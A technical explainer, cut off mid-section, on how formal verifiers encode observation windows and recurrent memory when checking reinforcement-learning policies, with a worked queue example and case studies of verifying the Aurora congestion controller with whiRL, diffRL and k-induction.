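# How observation histories and recurrent memory are encoded when verifying partially observable policies

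## What changes when a verified policy has memory

Formal verification of neural networks uses proof to determine whether a network can ever produce an output that its designers have ruled out, whereas testing checks only a sample of cases. Researchers first developed its tools for networks that turn one input into one output, such as image classifiers. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, a policy is the rule that turns an agent's observations into actions. The agent applies this rule repeatedly, and each action affects what it observes next. Many policies also carry information from one decision to the next, because the latest observation alone doesn't contain enough. *Memory* here means whatever a policy carries forward, either a list of the last few observations or a vector of numbers that a recurrent neural network updates at every step.

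A verifier that examines several decisions in a row has to describe how memory passes from each decision to the next and what memory may contain at the first one. Many of the results in this field depend on these starting contents, because allowing too much makes the verifier report failures that cannot happen, and allowing too little makes it miss real ones.

### One network, one query

Most networks in this literature are feedforward ReLU networks, in which numbers pass from an input layer through one or more hidden layers to an output layer, without loops. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit has two phases, on and off. Once every unit's phase is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, which computers handle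 well. Verification tools therefore search through the combinations of phases, ruling out as many as they can at once.

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) presents whiRL, a tool for checking policies that run parts of computer networks. Its queries take the standard form: a neural network N, a condition P on the input, and a condition Q on the output, where Q normally describes behaviour the designers do not want. The verifier searches for an input x such that P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and the verifier returns it as a counterexample. UNSAT means that none exists, so the unwanted behaviour is impossible for every input that P admits, even if there are infinitely many. The paper's toy network has two inputs, four ReLU units and one output. With no restriction on the input, and with Q stating that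 the output is zero or less, the answer is SAT because the input (1, 1) gives −18.

An UNSAT answer applies only to inputs in P. For a policy without memory, this limit is easy to accept because P is just a region of situations, such as "there is an obstacle straight ahead, give or take some sensor noise". Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe such single-decision checks as the most mature class of tools for policies. Once a policy has memory, P must cover the memory as well as the situation, even for a check of one decision.

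### Why policies carry memory, and in what form

A policy that observes seven jobs in a queue cannot tell from that number whether the queue is growing or shrinking. In a partially observable environment, the policy receives an observation that depends on the state, and several states can give the same observation. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a paper on the Storm verification tool, formalises this with a set of observations Z and a function that assigns one observation to every state, on the condition that states with the same observation offer the same actions. A policy in this setting maps the whole sequence of past observations and actions, plus the current observation, to an action. There are infinitely many such policies, and the same paper notes that verification over all of them is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Verifying a trained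 network is easier because training has already picked out one policy, but that policy still depends on the history.

Practical policies keep the history in a compact form. An *observation window* gives the policy the last H observations together; engineers also call it a history buffer or, when the observations are images, a frame stack. Aurora, a learned controller that sets sending rates on the Internet, has a window of ten observations with three statistics each, so its network takes 30 numbers. A recurrent network instead keeps a *hidden state*, a vector h that it updates at every step. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari and Marchesini, 2026) describes the hidden state as a compressed representation of the history. In the simplest version, the new vector is σ(W_x x + W_h h + b), where x is the newest observation,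 h is the old vector, W_x and W_h are learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. A linear layer then turns the new vector into the output.

### Memory as part of the state

Most of these methods come from model checking, which works on states and the steps between them. Each next state must depend only on the current one. A policy with memory breaks that rule if the state includes only the environment, so the state has to be a pair (e, m), where e is the environment's state and m is the policy's memory, which already includes the newest observation.

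A step from (e, m) to (e', m') is legitimate when four things hold together. The policy network, given m, outputs an action a. The environment can move from e to e' under that action. The new state e' gives the observation o. And the new memory m' is what the policy's update rule produces from m and o. For a window the update rule is the *shift constraint*,

w' = (o, w₁, w₂, …, w_{H−1}),

so that every entry moves one place along, the oldest drops out and the new observation takes the free place. For a hidden state the update rule is

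h' = f(h, o),

where f is the learned recurrent layer.

A window is strictly a special case of a hidden state in which f only shifts entries and has no learned weights, but the two differ greatly in practice. The entries of a window are observations with units and physical limits, so an engineer can write down the range of each and how neighbouring entries should relate. This is harder for a learned hidden state, because training determines what its entries represent.

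whiRL states the shift constraint in just this way for Aurora: the histories in the next state must equal the present ones moved by one place with one entry added, and any state for which this fails is not a successor. Eliyahu and colleagues remark that this also shrinks the search. Where they cannot write the step relation exactly, they make it too permissive on purpose. An UNSAT answer then remains valid, since every real step is still among the permitted ones, but a SAT answer may contain a step that the environment never takes. In the rest of this section the step relation is exact unless the text says otherwise, so that the effect of the starting memory shows by itself.

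With states and steps in hand, a question about k successive decisions becomes one query:

start(x₁) and step(x₁, x₂) and … and step(x_{k−1}, x_k) and (bad(x₁) or … or bad(x_k)).

The query is satisfiable exactly when some sequence of k states begins in an allowed state, takes only legitimate steps and includes a bad state. In this encoding, called *unrolling*, each state is the input to its own copy of the network, and constraints relate the inputs of each later copy to the inputs and output of the copy before it. whiRL combines the k copies side by side into one larger network and passes it to Marabou, an existing verifier for ordinary networks. When start(x₁) describes the real starting states, the method is *bounded model checking*, which searches for violations within a fixed number of steps.

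### Why k copies cost more than k times as much

A network with n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases. Unrolled over k decisions, it has kn units and up to 2^(kn) combinations. Eliyahu and colleagues give this growth as the reason most verification work had stayed with a single call of the network. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees*, a 2023 paper on replacing such networks with simpler models, describes the same obstacle. A check over T steps needs T copies of the policy and can become intractable.

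The worst case is a poor predictor of how long any particular run will take. For one requirement on Aurora, whose network has only 48 units, whiRL needed seconds up to k = 3, minutes for k from 4 to 6, and hours for k = 7 and 8, and it hit a 24-hour limit from k = 9 onwards. For a different requirement on the same network, it took seconds even at k = 10. How quickly the running time grows depends heavily on how many phase combinations the constraints eliminate early. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) also report that duplicating the network can increase the running time exponentially, and they use the shift constraint between copies to limit the search.

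### Three ways to start

An *unconstrained start* lets the memory at the first step take any value in its allowed range. A *reset start* sets it to the value the software assigns at the beginning of an episode, often all zeros. A *consistent start* allows only values that some real run could have produced.

Reset memories are a subset of the memories that real runs produce, which are a subset of all memories in range. Enlarging a query's start condition can add solutions but never removes one. An UNSAT answer from an unconstrained start therefore holds for every real run, and a SAT answer from a reset start is a real failure. But a SAT answer from an unconstrained start may depend on a memory that no run produces, which would make it a *spurious violation*. An UNSAT answer from a reset start does not cover step k + 1 or later, where there may be a *missed violation*, a real failure that the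 query excludes.

An unconstrained start also lets a single-decision query cover runs of any length with one copy of the network. Every decision in every run begins with some memory in the allowed range, so if the query returns UNSAT, the result holds for all of them. Similarly, in hardware verification, *VeriCHERI* (Duque Antón, Jauch and colleagues, 2024) checks a processor's memory protection from a symbolic starting state. The solver can go straight to any state that would break the property, and the results are valid for all time without unrolling from the processor's reset. *Beyond k-induction* (2019) describes a corresponding drawback in software verification, where a check that treats all program states as reachable can return counterexamples that lead to errors no execution reaches.

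Starting verification from exactly the hidden states consistent with the current observation would avoid both spurious and missed violations, but that set is likely to be hard to compute. In their survey, Marzari and colleagues define verification of a recurrent policy as deciding whether, given the current observation, there is a *feasible* hidden state, one that a realisable history could have produced, for which the output is unsafe. They list recurrent policies among the open challenges because the feasible set depends on the policy and has no simple description. In practice, people approximate it. An approximation that is too large keeps proofs valid but may introduce spurious violations. If it is too small, any counterexample found is real, but others may be missed. A set learned from samples can both include infeasible states and omit feasible ones.

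The hidden state h and the environment state e must also be able to occur together at the same step of a run. A hidden state that is possible with an obstacle on the left may be impossible in an empty corridor, even if each occurs in some run.

### A queue that starts empty

Take a queue that holds between 0 and 10 jobs, always a whole number. It starts empty, and its length changes by at most 1 per step, whatever the policy does. The policy has a window of length 2, consisting of the latest length u and the previous length v, and its output is

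N(u, v) = ReLU(u − v − 2) + ReLU(u − ReLU(u − v) − 4).

The output is effectively the number of jobs the policy throws away, which the designers always want to be 0.

The formula has a jump term and a level term. The jump term, ReLU(u − v − 2), is positive when the length has risen by more than 2 between readings. In the level term, u − ReLU(u − v) equals the smaller of u and v, so the term is positive when both readings are above 4.

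From an unconstrained start, the window may be any of the 11 × 11 = 121 pairs. The verifier can return (10, 0), where the jump term is 10 − 0 − 2 = 8, the level term is 0, and N = 8. This violation is spurious because the queue would have to gain ten jobs in one step. Of the 121 windows, 66 give a positive output, and 16 of those can occur, so the solver could also have returned a real violation. It returns whichever solution it finds first, and a SAT answer alone does not show whether that solution is one of the 16 real violations or the 50 spurious ones.

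At reset the window is (0, 0), because the software fills the missing previous reading with a zero. After five steps the latest length is at most 5 and the previous one at most 4, so the level term is 0. The jump term is also 0, because consecutive lengths differ by at most 1, so the query is correctly UNSAT. On the sixth step the window can reach (6, 5), where the level term is 6 − 1 − 4 = 1 and N = 1, so a check that stopped at five steps would miss the failure.

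For this queue, a search of eleven steps from (0, 0) covers every window that can occur, so it amounts to a full proof or refutation. The windows that take longest to reach are (10, 10) and (9, 10), at eleven steps each. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) treats the general case for finite machines, where the longest of all shortest paths between states, called the diameter, gives a depth beyond which a search finds no new states. Such a bound is seldom available for policies with real-valued inputs and a loosely modelled environment.

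Here, a start is consistent if u and v differ by at most 1. This condition leaves 31 windows, all of which real runs can produce. The jump term is 0 in all of them, (10, 0) is excluded, and the verifier finds (6, 5) or one of the 15 other real failures in a single decision.

| Start | Copies of the network | Answer | Example returned | Can it occur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1 | SAT | (10, 0), N = 8 | No |
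| Reset, five steps | 6 | UNSAT | none | |
| Reset, six steps | 7 | SAT | (6, 5), N = 1 | Yes |
| Consistent | 1 | SAT | (6, 5), N = 1 | Yes |

The network has three ReLU units, so seven copies have 21 units and up to 2²¹ (about two million) combinations of phases. The consistent start reaches the same failure with at most 8 combinations.

If the designers repair the policy by deleting the level term, so that N(u, v) = ReLU(u − v − 2), the policy becomes correct, and the choice of start matters even more. The unconstrained query still returns (10, 0), and adding steps does not help because the first window is already a counterexample. The reset query is UNSAT at every depth, but each result covers only runs of that depth. With the consistent start, a single query proves the policy correct for runs of any length.

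A popular way to avoid long unrollings reintroduces memory contents that no real run produces. The verifier computes a box that contains everything reachable after a few steps, then starts again from the box; the 2023 paper on decision trees does this with rectangles. Applying this to the queue's window, one step at a time from reset, gives a rectangle after three steps with u between 0 and 3 and v between 0 and 2. No real run reaches (3, 0), where N = 1, but the rectangle includes it because it records only the range of each entry and drops the relation between them. Marzari and Marchesini make the same objection to separate intervals for each neuron of a hidden state, which admit combinations of values that no interaction history yields.

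### The warm-up rule

The consistent start was easy to write by hand for the queue. It is laborious and error-prone to write when the history holds ten observations of three statistics each and the environment's reactions depend on the action. The step relation already contains the same information, and the verifier can extract it with *warm-up steps*. These are modelled steps placed before the decision being checked, so that modelled observations replace the arbitrary ones in the history.

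Suppose the query starts with an arbitrary window (o₀, o₋₁, …, o_{−(H−1)}), newest entry first, where only o₀ must agree with the starting state of the environment. After m modelled steps, the window holds o_m down to o_{m−H+1}, and any entries with a negative index are left over from the arbitrary start. These are gone once m reaches H − 1, and from then on every adjacent pair in the window is the result of one modelled step. With one step fewer, o₋₁ is still in the window, and the pair it forms with o₀ can be anything. If the encoding does not tie o₀ to the environment, H steps are needed.

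For the queue, H is 2, so one warm-up step is enough. From any starting window (u₀, v₀), one step gives (u₁, u₀), where u₁ and u₀ differ by at most 1 and v₀ has dropped out. This leaves the same 31 windows as the consistent start, without having to list them. The bad condition must apply only to the decision after warm-up. If it also applied to earlier windows, the check would again include the impossible window (10, 0).

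A proof needs a second part. Software fills a new window with something, and the filling need not obey the model. Let the repaired policy, ReLU(u − v − 2), run on a queue that begins with 5 jobs while the missing previous reading is still 0. The first window is (5, 0) and the output is 3. That failure is real, because the software does feed this window to the network, and the query after warm-up excludes it as a jump of five in one step. So the complete argument consists of

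1. a check from the reset start of the decisions at steps 0 to H − 2, during which some of the filling may still be in the window, and
2. a check from an unconstrained start of the decision that follows H − 1 warm-up steps.

If the check from reset and the query after warm-up are both UNSAT, no run ever violates the property. The check from reset would have found any violation at a step t of at most H − 2. If t is larger, the run's state H − 1 steps earlier was in the allowed range, and the steps from there to t were legitimate. That stretch of the run would therefore satisfy the query after warm-up, which has no solutions.

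The scheme resembles a proof by induction. Sheeran and colleagues give the hardware version, k-induction, with a base case that starts from the initial states and a step that starts from any state. Unlike warm-up, their step also assumes that the property held at the decisions before the last, which makes k-induction stronger. They also note that the longest chain of delay elements in a circuit is usually a lower bound on the depth that a proof needs. A window is a chain of H − 1 delays, since each entry is the previous value of its neighbour.

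A query can cover the H − 1 warm-up steps and the checked decision with one copy of the network rather than H. The warm-up copies would only choose actions, and the verifier can leave those actions free to take any value in the permitted range. The policy's own action is always in that range, so every segment of a real run still satisfies the constraints and an UNSAT answer remains a proof. With a window of ten and a network of 48 units, the query contains 48 units instead of 480.

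Leaving the warm-up actions free loosens the step relation, so a SAT answer may depend on an action during warm-up that the policy would never have chosen. This doesn't matter for the queue, because its length changes by at most 1 whatever the policy does. For other systems, it is sensible to try free actions first. If the answer is SAT and the counterexample looks doubtful, the network copies can be put back, starting with the latest step.

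Warm-up steps don't help hidden states in the same way as observation windows. An old entry drops out of a window after H steps, but a recurrent network's starting vector affects every later hidden state. If the hidden state is a single number updated by h' = h/2 + o, 1/1024 of the starting value remains after ten steps, which may or may not matter. If the update is a running total, h' = h + o, the full starting value remains forever. Leaving actions free during warm-up also saves little, because f is itself a network and every warm-up step needs a copy of it to update the memory. This is one reason work on recurrent policies has turned to other tools, such as the *inductive invariant*, a set that contains the starting states and that no step can leave.

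### What warm-up leaves in

After H − 1 steps the window agrees with the model, but an unreal memory may already have led the environment to a state that no real run reaches.

The original network, with both terms, can be given a second output that shuts off arrivals whenever the previous reading v is 3 or more. In a real run the queue can then grow from 0 to 4 but no further, because at length 4 the previous reading was 3 or more. The level term therefore stays at 0, and the policy is safe. A query, however, might start at the window (4, 0), whose two numbers are both lengths that the real queue takes. Since v is 0, arrivals stay open and the queue can grow to 5. The previous reading is then 4, so arrivals stop, and the queue can stay at 5. After these two steps the window is (5, 5), where N = 1. Every adjacent pair in this window obeys the model and the network chose every action, yet no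 real run contains a queue of length 5. More warm-up steps don't help, because the queue can remain at 5 indefinitely.

Sheeran and colleagues' first example circuit has the same feature. It is a ring of three bits that passes its values round, starting from (1, 0, 0), so exactly one bit is on at every step. The unreachable states (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) form a separate cycle. If the starting state is unconstrained, a query for whether the first two bits can both be on after m steps is therefore satisfiable for every m.

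To exclude such states, one proves a fact about reachability separately and adds it to the start condition. Duque Antón and colleagues do this for their processor. They assume at the start that the capability registers deny access to a protected address, then prove by induction from reset that the assumption keeps holding. In the queue, induction fails for "the length is at most 4" alone, since (4, 0) leads to length 5. It succeeds if we add "u and v differ by at most 1". If v is at most 2, then u is at most 3 and the next length is at most 4. If v is 3 or more, the length cannot rise. The invariant has to mention memory even though the length bound concerns the environment.

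Without such a fact, a SAT answer after warm-up is only a candidate failure, and the verifier still has to find a real run that leads to it. *Property Checking Without Inductive Invariants* (2016) describes a method that shortens proofs by adding possibly unreachable states to the starting set. In that method, a counterexample is genuine if its first state is a true initial state. Otherwise, the verifier can search forwards from reset for a path to that first state. In the original queue, this search reaches (6, 5) at the sixth step. In the queue with the shut-off, it does not reach (5, 5) at any depth, but a bounded search alone cannot rule out a longer path.

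## Finding violations in Aurora congestion control from any starting history

Congestion control is the task of deciding how fast a computer should send data over the Internet. Sending too slowly wastes capacity, while sending too fast fills the queues at routers along the path, which then drop packets. The sender doesn't know the path's capacity or how much traffic others are sending, so it must decide whether to speed up or slow down using only the acknowledgements that the receiver returns for packets that arrive. Aurora makes this decision with a neural network that reads a window of recent measurements. Verification researchers have mostly left the contents of that window unconstrained at the first step.

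### Aurora's window

Jay, Rotman and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Perspective on Internet Congestion Control*, introduced Aurora. They divide time into short consecutive intervals. The sender picks a rate at the start of each interval and keeps it until the next. From the acknowledgements it then computes three statistics:

- The latency gradient is the speed at which latency, the delay a packet experiences, changes during the interval. A gradient of 0.01 means that the delay grows by 10 milliseconds per second.
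- The latency ratio is the mean latency of the interval divided by the lowest mean latency of any interval in the connection so far.
- The sending ratio is the number of packets sent divided by the number acknowledged. It is 1 when nothing goes missing and 2 when half the packets do.

Aurora uses ratios rather than raw milliseconds because absolute latency differs from link to link. The network's 30 inputs are ten readings of three values each. Its single output, a, changes the sending rate. If a is zero or more, the sender multiplies its rate by 1 + 0.025a, and if a is negative, it divides the rate by 1 − 0.025a. An output of −1 cuts the rate by about 2.4%.

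Jay and colleagues note that the problem is partially observable because the window omits the sending rate itself, the lowest latency, the link's capacity and the number of other senders. They also trained versions with windows of different lengths. A window of two readings eventually earned about the same reward as a window of ten, but a single reading did not produce a comparable policy in the same amount of training. Two readings would be much easier to verify, since they need only six inputs and one warm-up step, but the main verification study used ten.

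The network has two hidden layers, of 32 and 16 units. The original used the hyperbolic tangent, a smooth activation function that the Marabou verifier did not support, so Eliyahu and colleagues replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network. The retrained network earned similar rewards. Their results hold for this version, and the original could behave differently on any particular window.

### A history that repeats one reading

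The earliest check appeared in a workshop paper, *Verifying Deep-RL-Driven Systems* (Kazak, Barrett and colleagues, 2019), which presented a tool called Verily and applied it to Custard, an earlier form of the same controller. Custard's window held throughput, loss rates, changes in latency, past sending rates and past rewards. Custard also used hyperbolic tangent units, and the researchers again trained a ReLU version.

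One query tests whether a sender alone on its link can stay stuck far below capacity. It requires all observations in the history to be equal, the sending rate to equal the rate at which acknowledgements return, no packets to be lost, and the neural network's output to leave the rate unchanged. The rate can range from 0 to 10⁹ megabits per second and the latency from 0 to 100 milliseconds, and these two values determine the reward. If the link does not change, the next history window is identical to the current one, so the policy repeats the same output forever.

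Kazak and colleagues ran this query with k = 2, but both decisions have the same input, so the query amounts to a single call of the network. Verily found no such window, even when the sending and received rates could differ slightly. Each query took about a minute.

The starting memory is carefully chosen. A steady sender on a steady link does fill its window with equal readings, so a counterexample would have been hard to dismiss. The UNSAT result covers very little, though. The query excludes a controller that repeatedly raises its rate and then lowers it by the same amount, even though that controller would waste just as much capacity. The researchers left more complex specifications and larger values of k to future work.

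### whiRL's step and its starting set

In whiRL, a state of Aurora consists only of the window. whiRL therefore models only the memory m from the pair (e, m) of environment and memory.

Besides the shift constraint, Eliyahu and colleagues require that the network's output in the present state determine the sending rate stored in the newest entry. But the three statistics include only the ratio of packets sent to packets acknowledged, not the sending rate itself. Sending 2% faster leaves that ratio at 1 on a half-empty link but raises it on a full one. Because the state doesn't include the link's capacity, the output cannot determine the new reading, so the step relation has to leave that reading largely unconstrained.

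They set I = true, which leaves the starting state unconstrained, because a congestion controller should work correctly from any starting point, for instance after a route changes or other senders arrive or leave.

Requiring the controller to cope with every network condition justifies starting the environment in any state, but it does not justify starting the memory with any contents. It only requires admitting every window that some sequence of network conditions could produce, which is the consistent start. This includes unusual windows, such as one just after a route change that holds six readings from the old path and four from the new one. The condition I = true also admits windows that no sequence of conditions could produce.

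A few windows look impossible but can occur, so the condition for a consistent start must allow them. The latency ratio is measured against the lowest latency since the connection began. If traffic moves to a path with twice the delay, the ratio stays near 2 from then on, even with empty queues and a latency gradient of 0. A condition that allowed high ratios only after recent latency growth would wrongly exclude this case and could lead to missed violations.

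### Four requirements and their results

Eliyahu and colleagues checked four properties, all of which apply when every latency gradient in the window lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and every latency ratio between 1.00 and 1.01, meaning delay is flat and close to its minimum. Property 3 is a safety property, so a single bad decision violates it. The others are liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, so only an endless run of bad decisions violates them.

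| Property | Sending ratio, all ten readings | Behaviour that violates it | Result | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | exactly 1 | keeps the same rate for ever (output always 0) | none found up to k = 10 | seconds |
| 2 | exactly 1 | never raises the rate (output always 0 or less) | violated at k = 2 | seconds |
| 3 | at least 2 | fails to lower the rate once (output 0 or more) | violated at k = 1 | seconds |
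| 4 | at least 2 | never lowers the rate (output always 0 or more) | none found up to k = 8, then timeouts | seconds at first, over 24 hours from k = 9 |

In the counterexample to property 2, Aurora encounters excellent network conditions but repeatedly lowers its rate until it reaches the minimum, where it stays. Property 2 fails if neither of the two decisions in the loop raises the rate. Because property 1 holds, they cannot both leave it unchanged, so at least one must lower it, and the rate falls each time the loop repeats. If the output were −1 at each decision, the rate would halve in about 28 decisions.

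The counterexample to property 3 is a window with high and fluctuating packet loss. The network outputs exactly 0 for this window, leaving the sending rate unchanged, which is the mildest violation the query allows. A second query requiring a higher output, such as at least 0.5, would show whether the policy ever speeds up markedly under heavy loss.

The researchers call their choice of ranges "fairly ad hoc", and the results do not carry over to a latency ratio of 1.02. They also warn that the negative results depend on the training data and on how long they trained the network, and that a deployed system may have extra rules that override the network.

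They also used the properties as an acceptance test during training, checking the network over seven episodes. Properties 1 and 4 held after the first episode, and properties 2 and 3 failed throughout. They suggest that the reward function punishes some situations heavily, so the network quickly learns to avoid those but may never learn other properties. The starting history may also explain the failures. If a counterexample's history window cannot arise in training, the network receives no reward or penalty there, so more training would not directly correct it.

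### Loops produce their own history

A liveness violation lasts forever, but a query covers a fixed number of decisions. whiRL therefore searches for a run in which the same window occurs twice. Because the policy depends only on the window, the steps between the two occurrences can repeat indefinitely.

If a run returns to its starting window after p steps, that window must repeat every p readings. Each step moves every reading one place along, so after p steps the reading from place i is in place i + p. The window is the same as before, so the two places must have held equal readings from the start. With p = 2, the window has the form x, y, x, y and so on, where x and y are complete readings of three statistics, and the next window is y, x, y, x and so on. Properties 1 and 2 fix the sending ratio at 1, which leaves two free numbers per reading, or 20 for an unrestricted window of ten readings.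 A loop of length 2 leaves only four, and a loop of length 3 leaves six. The restriction disappears only when the loop is as long as the window.

The pattern also removes the need for warm-up steps, because ten steps around the loop produce the same window again from modelled readings. Since the loop could have produced its own starting window, an arbitrary history is much less of a concern for property 2 than for property 3, where a single decision follows ten readings that may be unrelated.

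A real connection may not be able to enter a loop that whiRL returns, since I = true lets the run begin inside it. The environment may also be unable to keep supplying x and y in turn.

An UNSAT answer does not rule out every violation. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that a system can also fail forever without repeating a state, and that bounded model checking cannot detect such runs. This matters for Aurora because its inputs are real numbers, and measured latencies rarely repeat exactly. A controller that kept misbehaving on slightly different windows would violate property 4 in practice, but no query of this form would detect it. Proofs over unlimited runs need the methods that later work applied to Aurora.

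### Readings that contradict each other

The four properties bound each number separately, so they permit combinations that the definitions rule out. For example, all ten gradients in a window could be 0.01 while the latency ratios fall from 1.010 in the oldest reading to 1.001 in the newest. Every number is in range. The gradients mean that latency rose throughout every interval. But the ratio's denominator, the lowest latency, can only stay the same or decrease, so the ratio can fall only if the mean latency falls. Latency would therefore have to drop suddenly at all nine boundaries between intervals. A route change could cause one such drop, but is unlikely to cause nine in a row.

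A window can be impossible even when the ratios don't fall. Suppose that latency changes at a constant speed within each interval and has no jumps between intervals. Let each interval last c times the lowest latency, and let that lowest latency stay the same. If g is the gradient and r the latency ratio, consecutive readings then satisfy

r_{i+1} − r_i = c (g_i + g_{i+1}) / 2.

With c = 1, ten gradients of 0.01 would raise the ratio by 0.01 per interval, or 0.09 from the oldest reading to the newest. The properties allow the ratio a total range of 0.01, so a steady gradient must be below about 0.0011, roughly a ninth of what the query permits.

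For fixed c, this equation is linear, and so is a version that tolerates some noise. Marabou accepts linear constraints on a network's inputs, so nine constraints would remove these contradictions from a query without adding any copies of the network.

Warm-up steps would add a lot of computation here and achieve almost nothing with whiRL's step relation. For property 3, nine warm-up steps that include the policy add nine copies of the network, or 432 ReLUs. Property 4, which has the same high-loss range, timed out at ten copies. The larger problem is that the step relation puts few limits on each new reading, so after nine warm-up steps the window is still nearly arbitrary. Warm-up helps only if the model relates each reading to the one before it. For latency, that relation is the equation above, which a query can impose directly.

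Sending ratios could have a similar relation. When a lone sender has overloaded a link of fixed capacity, acknowledgements come back at a constant rate, so the sending ratio changes by the same factor as the sending rate. If the network's output is between −1 and 1, each ratio is within 2.5% of the previous one, which is again a linear constraint. Keeping the policy in the warm-up steps would be more exact, but each new ratio would then be the old one multiplied by a factor that depends on the network's output, and Marabou does not support products of two unknowns.

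This casts doubt on the counterexample to property 3 for a lone sender on a fixed link, but not for a sender sharing a link with other traffic. The counterexample's loss rates are high and fluctuate. For a lone sender, large fluctuations between consecutive readings would require outputs far larger than 1. On a shared link, loss can jump when another sender starts or stops, so this history may well occur. Since whiRL does not model the link, its answer does not distinguish the two settings.

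Even a real window of this kind might not show a mistake. Some packets are lost for reasons unrelated to congestion, such as a phone moving between base stations, and slowing down does not prevent those losses. Jay and colleagues designed Aurora partly to distinguish this random loss from congestion. Their reward adds 10 times the throughput and subtracts 1,000 times the latency and 2,000 times the share of lost packets, so if half of all packets are lost regardless of the sending rate, slowing down only lowers the reward. In training, random loss never exceeded 5%, which gives a sending ratio of about 1.05, so the designers of property 3 could reasonably attribute a ratio of 2 to congestion. The same limit means that such windows were rare in training. Training runs began at no more than 1.5 times the link's bandwidth, and ten readings of 2 or more would normally require Aurora to have raised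 its rate much higher.

The loop for property 2 is more plausible. An endless loop cannot have a net rise in latency, because the latency ratio must return to its earlier value and the lowest latency cannot keep falling forever. For a loop of length 2 with equal intervals, the gradients of x and y must cancel, and the equation then makes their latency ratios equal. Adding these two conditions to whiRL's query would leave two free variables instead of four.

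The simplest candidate is a window of ten identical readings with gradient 0, latency ratio 1 and sending ratio 1. An uncongested link can sustain these readings because, if the sender slows down, delay stays at its minimum, no packets are lost, and the next reading is the same.

A steady window, in which all readings are identical, counts as a loop of any length, so the UNSAT answers for property 1 mean that no steady window in the range gives an output of exactly 0. The output of a ReLU network varies continuously with its input, and the steady windows form one connected region, so if the output were positive at one of them and negative at another, it would have to be 0 somewhere in between. The retrained network therefore either raises its rate at every steady window in the range or lowers it at every one. Running the network once on the simplest window would show which. If the output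 is negative, the sender would keep slowing down forever on an idle link, and property 2 fails in reality. If it is positive, whiRL's loop must alternate between two different readings, and someone would have to show that a link can do the same.

Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, searched traces of a trained Aurora with a ten-reading window for cases in which it cut its rate under nearly perfect conditions, defined as very low latency and a sending ratio under 1.2 in all ten readings. They then penalised the behaviour and retrained the network, and report that undesirable behaviour became much less frequent in all three systems they studied. Since the windows came from traces, their histories were consistent by construction, so some rate cuts of the kind in property 2 are probably genuine. The traces do not confirm the loop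 itself, because they show only occasional cuts, which are much less serious than a rate that falls for ever. The conditions also differ, since a ratio of 1.2 allows one packet in six to be lost, whereas property 2 allows no loss.

### Wider ranges in a 2026 study

whiRL's properties cover a narrow set of conditions. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, went for breadth instead. Their framework, diffRL, compares two copies of the same policy. One receives any window x in the operating range, and the other receives x + s, where s is a small change. The copies represent alternative inputs at the same moment, so no shift constraint links them, and the query covers a single decision.

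For Aurora they used a window of three readings, citing the earlier finding that two do about as well as ten. This gives nine inputs, to which they attached a larger network with layers of 128 units, again with ReLU in place of the hyperbolic tangent. They checked three properties with changes of up to 0.01:

1. If the share of acknowledged packets rises, the controller should not switch from speeding up to slowing down.
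2. It should not switch in this way if the latency ratio falls.
3. Small changes to any of the inputs should not reverse its direction.

Unlike whiRL, they treat the network's output as the mean of a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5, from which the sender draws its action. A query therefore counts a reversal only if one mean is at least 0.25 and the other is at most −0.25. They put the chance that each drawn action then has the same sign as its mean at about 40%, although their formula, the square of Φ(0.5), gives about 48%. If a sender does draw its actions at random, an output of 0 doesn't keep the rate constant, and whiRL's property 1 applies only to a version of Aurora that always uses the mean.

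Zangooei and colleagues gave three solvers up to 600 seconds per query: Marabou, the mixed-integer solver Gurobi, and Alpha-Beta-CROWN, which bounds the outputs layer by layer and splits the input range. When each input could vary over the middle 70% of its range, all three solvers proved all three properties. Over the full range, Gurobi found a violation of each property, and the other two solvers ran out of time.

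The proofs cover only about 4% of the full input box's volume, because each of the nine inputs is limited to 70% of its range and 0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04. Trimming both ends of each range also removes the most common conditions. If the share of acknowledged packets can range from 0 to 1, the middle 70% runs from 0.15 to 0.85, which excludes every interval with less than 15% packet loss. On a good connection, Aurora spends most of its time in those excluded intervals.

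Zangooei and colleagues address impossible histories, accepting that some windows are more common than others because past actions influence later readings. They argue that including too many windows does no harm to a proof, and that anyone who judges a counterexample uncommon can exclude it by tightening the ranges for the inputs and the changes. However, tightening ranges is a poor way to exclude contradictory readings, because any range that excludes the contradiction also excludes real windows. In the rising-latency example, a gradient of 0.01 and a falling ratio are each possible, but they can't occur together.

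Their framework offers a better method, which is to add linear constraints between the past values of a quantity in a window. They use these constraints to exempt reasonable behaviour from a property, as with a sender whose bandwidth measurements had been rising until the latest one, but the method would work equally well for excluding impossible windows. For Aurora they report only the solvers' verdicts, so the three violations over the full range may be real or spurious. With three readings, the latency equation would add only two constraints. They would apply to x alone, because x + s includes measurement noise, and noisy measurements need not be consistent with one another.

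## Proving Aurora's properties over runs of any length

Eliyahu and colleagues found no loop of up to ten decisions in which Aurora never changes its rate under good conditions. Their method could not rule out longer loops, and a congestion controller may make thousands of decisions. To close this gap, Amir and colleagues extended whiRL to create whiRL 2.0, which adds *k-induction*, a proof method that shows that no run of k steps, starting from any state, can violate the property.

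### Induction over several steps

Take a safety property first, and suppose that some run reaches a bad state. Look at the first time this happens. Either it happens within the first k states of the run, or at least k good states come directly before it. k-induction deals with each case in a separate query. The base query is ordinary bounded model checking from the allowed starting states. The step query looks for k + 1 consecutive states of which only the last is bad:

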